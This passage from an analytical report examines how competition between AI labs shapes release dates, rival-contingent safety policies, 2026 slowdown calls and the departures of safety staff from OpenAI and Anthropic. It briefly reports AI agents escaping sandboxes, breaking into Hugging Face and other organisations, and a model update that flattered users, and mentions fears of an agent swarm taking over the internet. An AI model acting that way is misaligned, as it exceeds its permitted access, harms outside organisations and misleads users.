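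Better evidence would be a launch date that moved after news about a rival, an internal message that gave the rival as the reason, or testimony from someone who took part in the decision. The closest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The conference date had been public for months. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's executives had wanted to show the model before Google's event.

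If the report is accurate, competition from Google influenced the release date, which limited testing to one week. We cannot tell from this how long the tests would have lasted without Google, because OpenAI might still have chosen an early date to please customers or investors.

There is no public evidence of this kind for most other early releases. Microsoft plainly hoped to take customers from Google when it added a chatbot to Bing, but that does not explain why it missed or ignored the complaint from India.

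### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The labs' own policies are better evidence that competition matters, because they describe in advance what a company would do under pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

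The reasoning is that once people can get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. This is sometimes true, but two models can be more dangerous than one, for example if an attacker can combine their different weaknesses. OpenAI would also be judging the added risk of a product it wanted to sell.

Under the clause, OpenAI must remain stricter than its rival. If every lab followed the same clause, none could be the first to relax its safeguards, because none could go below the others. But if a single lab ignored the clause and lowered its standards, all the others could then lower theirs most of the way to its level.

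In its 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a commitment to delay only for certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

Armstrong and colleagues predict that when everyone in a race knows who is ahead, the leader is careful in proportion to its lead, and Anthropic's new rule is close to this. The promise is therefore weakest when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut testing is greatest. Anthropic may be right that it would achieve little by pausing alone, but competitors can now cite its policy as a reason not to pause either.

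These clauses show that both companies expected pressure from rivals and wanted to be able to respond, but they are not evidence that either company weakened a particular model's safeguards because of a competitor.

### Money on both sides

Anthropic and OpenAI both had strong financial reasons to keep releasing models in 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to list its shares, and that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, though its listing had slipped towards 2027. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critical essay for Tech Policy Press, notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares at such prices expect fast growth,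 and a delayed flagship model puts that growth in doubt.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI, wrote in a personal capacity that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep companies building AI they believe could cause human extinction. That fear has much the same effect as a higher *e* in the race model, because it makes losing look worse. Marks was explaining why companies build these systems at all, so his statement isn't evidence of why any of them chose a particular launch date.

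Mistakes can also be expensive. In February 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after people noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. Some of the fall probably reflected fear of Microsoft, which had presented its new Bing the day before, and investors may have thought Google was behind. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later, even though its own reviewers had reportedly judged it not ready.

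OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are better counter-evidence. It slowed Astra's release in August, paused some training for two weeks, and in September cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning at the time. In a simple race, the trailing lab should be the most tempted to rush, yet OpenAI accepted delays that could put its main rival further ahead.

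OpenAI kept competing, however. According to Nolan, the company told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, less than a week before it released Astra. A lab can delay a release without falling far behind if it keeps working on the next model. Pausing training sets it back further because it also delays later models.

### The calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives," could make AI's risks worse. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He now thought that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research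 and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
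2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step is like the inspector in the two-lab example. It could keep labs careful if each was willing to test properly as long as the others did. If labs minded losing so much that they would cut testing even then, they would need the second step, the binding rule.

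The same day, Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, was selling Anthropic a large amount of data-centre capacity.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf thought the company leading the race should not set its pace. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit the leader, but the leader also has the most to lose if only some of its rivals comply. Altman supported the idea even though his company was behind.

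Less than a week later, on September 18, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The complaint relied mainly on the public replies to Amodei's essay from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

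A court will have to decide whether public support for an essay amounts to an agreement between competitors. The plaintiffs objected to rivals privately agreeing to slow down together. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If each lab would rush even against a careful rival, no lab will slow down on its own, and the plaintiffs' reading of the law forbids the private agreement that might slow them all.

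Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work. Government help looked unlikely at the time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation.

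Eleven days after the lawsuit, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

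Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the share of computing power that each lab spends on making its models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If the labs keep racing but must each spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance is still about 54%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

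The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then set the strength of competition so that labs would race that fast. The model is therefore not evidence that competition makes real labs hurry, though it can indicate how much a common rule might achieve if it does. It also leaves out labs' revenue from customers, so it is more informative about the speed of research than about release dates.

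Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on November 30 that the company had delayed training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the company delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

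Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Shares in Anthropic, which was publicly traded by then, rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. This is weak evidence that restraint costs a company little, because the share price was already recovering. It had been below $83 the week before and had risen about 10% before the announcement.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself. A company in a race would be expected to accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if its rivals had to wait too. Anthropic may also have wanted to try a short wait first, since Amodei described the company's measures as first steps.

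## Why did safety staff leave between 2020 and 2025?

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, with several other former OpenAI employees. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said the group had their own idea of how to build AI safely, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's. He denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over selling products as such.

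The journalist Karen Hao gives a harsher account in her book *Empire of AI*. According to Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Hao writes that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse." Both versions can be true, since people who distrust their boss have an extra reason to stop arguing. But the harsher account is hearsay, and the Amodeis now compete with Altman.

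Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in the spring of 2023, was a pioneer of neural networks rather than a member of the safety staff. After *The New York Times* reported his exit on May 1, he objected to the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He also mentioned his age, 75. Nothing in his explanation connects his departure to Google's public release of Bard six weeks before the *Times* report.

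### The attempt to remove Altman

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Altman. The directors said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire him, left the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had told Altman he was fired and then changed sides, also left the board.

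The directors testified about Altman's conduct in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and their explanation differed from earlier speculation that they had discovered a dangerous new model. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. McCauley also described lies and resistance to oversight, and said senior leaders had brought concerns to the board. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." He had considered his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said he later supported Altman's return because he feared the company would be destroyed.

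Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI on Musk's claims (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)), but it did not decide whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

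The dispute was partly about safety checks on releases. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article by Hao in *The Atlantic*, reports that the directors already knew about a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules. The board was OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft. The directors seem to have treated the breach as one example of a wider problem with Altman's candour.

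The crisis also changed how some safety staff saw the company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, told the jury she had worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher, already had doubts and said the crisis "sort of sealed the deal."

### The Superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human, before anyone built one. Companies train today's models partly by having people judge their answers. A person can tell whether a model has summarised an article well, but could not reliably judge the work of a superintelligence. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control such a system.

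The team's four-year plan was to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it could be trusted, and then use a great deal of computing power to have it do most of the remaining research. To check the AI, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour, examine the model's inner workings, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to see whether its tests caught them.

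All this needed computing power, or "compute," and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total later grew fivefold, the same amount would be just 4% of it. It was also unclear who would get the compute. At the start of the announcement, OpenAI tied the 20% to the new team's work, but further down it promised the compute to the whole problem and said it expected many teams to contribute.

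There was also no public schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to a person familiar with the team, nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the last year. The team lasted a little over ten months. By then it should have received about 4% at a rate of 5% a year, or less than 2% under the last interpretation.

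Kahn's six sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. They also said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

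Kahn does not report how much compute the team received, so OpenAI may have kept its promise on the loosest reading. But the repeated refusals suggest that OpenAI did not mean to give the team a large share of its compute. If it had, it would have had little reason to keep turning down requests from a team so far below that share.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, losing Sutskever cannot fully explain the shortage. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

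### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, the day after GPT-4o launched, that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial," and that he was moving on to a project that was personally meaningful to him. He soon founded his own AI company. According to Kahn's sources, he had played no part in running the team since November 2023.

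Leike resigned the same week and gave his reasons on May 17. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities," until they reached "a breaking point." He wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" for years, and that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. He did not name GPT-4o or any other model. He later joined Anthropic.

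OpenAI then dissolved the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members they would move to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted the company to focus more on testing the models it was developing, with a "very tight feedback loop," than on theories about how to control future models.

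A reasonable argument for the reorganization is that researchers who work alongside the people building a model can test their ideas on it sooner, and their colleagues have more reason to use the results. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority under the new structure. A separate team, however, can keep working on a distant problem while everyone else prepares the next launch, and Leike complained that OpenAI had not protected that kind of work.

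Others left around the same time. Kokotajlo had quit in April, saying he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI." Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced on May 22 that she had resigned. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that she shared Leike's concerns and had others about how OpenAI made decisions, kept records and enforced its own policies.

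Fortune (2024) said Altman's direct role in the departures was unclear, but that it was "difficult to imagine" the tone he set had nothing to do with them. That is a fair guess about Leike and Kokotajlo, who both blamed OpenAI's leaders, but it has less support for people who gave no reason for leaving.

### Did half of the long-term safety staff leave?

The best-known estimate of these departures comes from Kokotajlo. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 26, 2024), he estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of future AGI and that only about 16 were left, a loss of about 47% in roughly the first eight months of 2024.

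The estimate is rough, because OpenAI published no headcount to check it against and Kokotajlo had left in April, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. Small errors in his numbers would change the result a good deal. The loss would be 39% if 17 of 28 people remained, and 53% if 15 of 32 did. But he was clearly describing real losses, since Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, and together those ten account for most of the 14 departures he estimated.

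The figure covers only people working on the long-term risks of AGI. In October, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, without mentioning that this was one former employee's estimate. That phrase also covers the many people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current products, and nobody has shown that half of them left. The estimate also does not show whether the losses were higher than normal turnover.

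Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products. He suspected that many of them shared his view that the company was not ready for AGI, but he did not claim to know everyone's reasons for leaving. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate."

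John Schulman, a co-founder on Goldman's list, gave a different reason. When he left for Anthropic that August, he wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not the reason. Six months later he left Anthropic for a start-up Murati had founded. People who move between labs may be looking for better safety practices, or they may just want a different job.

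### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. OpenAI was dissolving AGI Readiness, the team he led, which advised the company and the outside world on preparing for AGI. He objected to growing limits on what he could publish. He also wanted to be independent, because people often dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype.

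Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He still encouraged people to work there, and Altman had commented on a draft of his post. OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to models for his new work, but he had not decided whether to accept because this might compromise his independence. An OpenAI spokesperson said independent research would let him have an impact "on a wider scale."

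Brundage's role had shrunk as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and his economics researchers were moving to the company's new chief economist. Meyer thought this may have been a final straw. Many early employees of fast-growing companies have left for similar reasons, but Brundage did not mention these changes in his post or respond to Meyer's questions before publication.

Campbell was on Brundage's team and could have moved to another job at OpenAI. She told the jury that she left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted there. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but her explanation is modest and fits the documented fact that OpenAI dissolved her team.

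### New leaders for preparedness

Two heads of OpenAI's preparedness work, which covers tests for catastrophic dangers, left that role in less than a year, though neither left the company at the time. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. A former senior employee told Obsolete that for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all."

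In April 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team about three weeks earlier. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. OpenAI said it had divided preparedness work among several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governing it. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group.

Candela's reason is plausible, and spreading the work across several teams may make it less dependent on one person. But turnover among senior staff was high. In May 2024 OpenAI put five senior employees besides Altman on a new safety committee. By April 2025 Schulman had left, Mądry had changed roles, and Lilian Weng, the company's head of safety, had left, saying that she wanted to try something new.

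### The exit agreements

The week Sutskever and Leike left, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed one reason why former employees had said so little. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the passage of her report that Willison quotes, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, it was worth millions of dollars.

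A letter that Piper obtained gave people 60 days to sign, but in some cases OpenAI allowed only a week. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell them only in sales the company arranged. When some people resisted signing, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from these sales. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that people who did sign became personally liable, without any limit, for harm they later caused to the company's finances or reputation.

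The terms became public largely because Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman apologised on May 18 and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, according to Piper's report, as quoted by Hasnain. But Altman had signed company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, and Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee that they had to sign to keep theirs. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but that explanation is harder to accept for Kwon because his letter stated the condition in plain language.

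On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism and to remove it from future exit papers, NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. Kwon apologised for the distress. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as applying to "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote that, apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released. She included Sutskever in that group and thought Anthropic's leaders probably belonged to it too.

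### What earlier silence means

Because of the agreements, the lack of complaints from people who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 is poor evidence that most of them had no serious objection.

Suppose that 100 people leave and 50 of them have serious complaints about safety. If they are free to talk and half of the 50 speak up, 25 of the 75 who stay silent, or 33%, have complaints. If fear of breaking an agreement silences all but five of the 50, 45 of the 95 who stay silent, or 47%, have complaints. Silence is a fairly good sign that someone was content in the first case, but almost no evidence of it in the second, because the share with complaints is nearly the same as the 50% among everyone who left.

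Many people who stayed silent under such an agreement probably had nothing to say or signed without much thought, so their silence is not evidence of a hidden complaint either. The agreement also makes praise less informative, although it did not oblige anyone to praise OpenAI. For example, Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI when he left, about six months after he had tried to remove Altman and accused him of lying.

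Silence since May 2024 is more informative, but former employees still have reasons to be careful. Kokotajlo had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, so he was free to criticise the company but not to reveal everything he knew. Those who own shares also lose money if their criticism hurts the company.

### The reasons they gave

The table sorts the main reasons that people gave for leaving. Some people appear more than once.

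| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| A particular release | Nobody |
| Too few resources | Leike |
| Lack of trust in the company's leaders | Kokotajlo, and the Amodeis by Hao's account |
| The company's priorities or procedures | Leike, Krueger |
| Freedom to speak or publish | Hinton, Brundage |
| No suitable role for the work they wanted to do | Campbell |
| Other plans | Dario Amodei, Sutskever, Schulman, Weng |

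Distrust of a company's leaders is easy to confuse with disagreement over its safety policies. In an online discussion about why people had left, one former OpenAI employee wrote that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in their decision, but bad safety policies were not. Better tests or later launch dates might not have done much to keep someone like this from leaving.

Leike and Kokotajlo come closest to blaming a release. Leike resigned within days of GPT-4o's hurried launch and complained about "shiny products," but he described a much longer disagreement. Kokotajlo later told *The New York Times* about the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, but said he had lost trust gradually.

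## Who left in 2026, and what reasons did they give?

In the second week of February 2026, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were quitting. The two best-known leavers had quite different complaints, although *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported the exits together as warnings about the risks of AI.

### The February resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a farewell letter that he had often seen how hard it was to "let our values govern our actions." He said people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most," though he saw the same failing in himself and in society. Gizmodo reported that he wanted work that would let him act on his principles. Anthropic did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

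The letter is hard to use as evidence because Sharma did not tie these pressures to any particular model or decision. He may have meant launch schedules or almost any other pressure that makes people in a fast-growing company compromise.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI after two years as a researcher there. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which it had begun testing that week. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that a company living off advertisements would be tempted to use this to manipulate them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers.

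Hitzig objected to a way of making money from a product that hundreds of millions of people already used, so more testing of the underlying model would not have addressed her objection.

### OpenAI's losses in January

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in early January, after a leave of absence. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that she had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

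The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI fired Beiermeister for her opposition, though the headline implies it. Executives who work on safety routinely object to products, so almost any of them who lost a job would have opposed something beforehand. The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI's explanation is true either.

Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, an extract from a press report, describes two other exits. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on model policy at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in January. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on AI reasoning, left OpenAI the same month after seven years. He said he wanted to do types of research that were hard to do there. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had turned down his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief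 scientist.

Tworek was not on the safety staff, but Jan Leike, who was, also complained about a shortage of computing power when he resigned in 2024. Many people took Leike's complaint as a sign that OpenAI neglected safety. If the company also refused computing power to a leading researcher on reasoning, part of the explanation may be that it neglected any long-term research that did not help the next product. That would still be bad for safety, but it would not mean that OpenAI had singled out safety.

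### The July reorganisation at OpenAI

In July OpenAI lost two senior people from its safety and alignment work within a few days. Joshua Achiam, who had been there for nearly nine years, resigned first. He had led the Mission Alignment team until February, when OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months and gave him the title "chief futurist."

Four days after Achiam's resignation, by Gizmodo's count, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving too. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024. His work included the tests for dangerous capabilities that OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework.

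Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the company was merging its safety and research organisations. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical essay about the change.

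Chen gave the company's faster pace as one reason for the merger. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn," and that this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety."

Before Chen's memo, most of the evidence that OpenAI was in more of a hurry had come from anonymous testers. The memo is better evidence because Chen ran the research organisation and had no reason to exaggerate. But a release cycle is the time from one model to the next, not the time testers get with each model. A lab could halve its release cycle without cutting testing time if it automated its tests or tested several models at once. The memo shows that safety staff had to handle more launches in a year, and that the company's leaders knew this was causing difficulties.

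The essay argues that Chen presented speed as the reason safety could not slow the company down, but in the sentence it quotes from his memo, he wrote only that speed had increased the demands on safety. The essay also claims that departing safety leaders all cited some version of the same problem, a structure that did not match OpenAI's mission. It quotes nothing from Heidecke or Achiam to support this, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports no complaint from either.

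Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and, in 2025, chaired the Safety Advisory Group, had left OpenAI in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

Within about a month, OpenAI also lost leaders outside its safety teams: Fidji Simo, who was second to Altman and had health problems; Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer; and Brad Lightcap, its former chief operating officer. Axios concluded that strategy drove the changes, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. One Axios source called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

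This explanation came from unnamed people and suits OpenAI, which would rather have investors read about a planned refresh than an exodus. It is also more convincing for the heads of sales and operations than for Achiam, who had already lost his team. Still, people who sell the product are leaving at the same time as those who test it, so a dispute over safety may not explain every exit.

### Should safety teams report to a head of research?

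Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, so that a safety team doesn't first see a model when it is nearly finished.

Shorter release cycles make this argument stronger. If a final safety review takes three weeks and a lab launches a model every six months, the review takes up about 12% of the cycle, and most managers will put up with it. If the lab launches one every six weeks, the review takes up half the cycle, and there will be constant pressure to cut it. A lab can relieve some of this pressure by moving safety work into training, where faults are also easier to repair. For example, one update to GPT-4o made it flatter its users. A safety researcher who had helped choose the update's training scores might have caught the fault weeks before the launch tests, which missed it.

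According to The Next Web, critics of the merger answered that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety. If a safety team wants another month and a research team wants to launch, she may settle the disagreement before the chief executive or the board hears about it. Staff who raise objections also depend on the research organisation for promotions and computing power.

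The merger took away less formal power than this suggests, because the chief executive already had the final say and the safety teams had no veto. A separate safety team can, however, make sure that bad news reaches the lab's leaders without passing through somebody who would prefer good news. A lab could get most of both advantages by placing safety researchers in the training teams and letting them take objections directly to a committee of the board.

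Events since the July merger give the critics only mixed support. In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests, and Jain, who now worked under the head of research and safety, explained the decision to the press. Safety concerns could therefore still stop a flagship model under the new structure. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure over its agents' break-ins at the time, so this one cancellation does not show how the structure will work when the company is under less pressure.

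The merger was badly timed. According to Axios, WIRED described a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversaw alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models, just as those models were found to be escaping their sandboxes and hacking other organisations.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew by far the most attention, though he had not worked on safety. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining (the first phase of training) at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. In September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry altogether. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

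News reports disagree about when Coxon posted. Nolan wrote that it was on Monday, which would have been September 7. A Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), puts the post late on Tuesday, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also gives Tuesday. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, date it to September 9.

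The date can be determined from the post itself, because X gives every post a number that encodes when it was posted. Coxon's number corresponds to 12:04 a.m. on September 9 in Coordinated Universal Time, which was 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday, September 8, in California. Hiscott and Hendrycks are therefore right by universal time, and the two Tuesday reports are right by American time. It was not Monday in any time zone.

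"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, but he criticised them for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Anthropic's staff, he thought, understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first." They believed that no rival would be as responsible, and therefore that the best hope of a safe outcome was for Anthropic to win.

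The criticism of OpenAI is too sweeping, because plenty of people there were clearly thinking about the stakes. The day before Coxon's post, Pachocki, the company's top scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. They were a minority of the company, and signing a petition is easy, so Coxon may be right about the typical employee.

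His criticism of Anthropic would apply even if everyone there were careful and sincere. If Anthropic's staff are right that their rivals are less careful, it may make sense for them to stay ahead. But employees of another lab can believe the same about Anthropic. Both labs will then speed up, believing they are right to do so, and at least one must be wrong about which is more careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under so much pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

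Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about the future. He said a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

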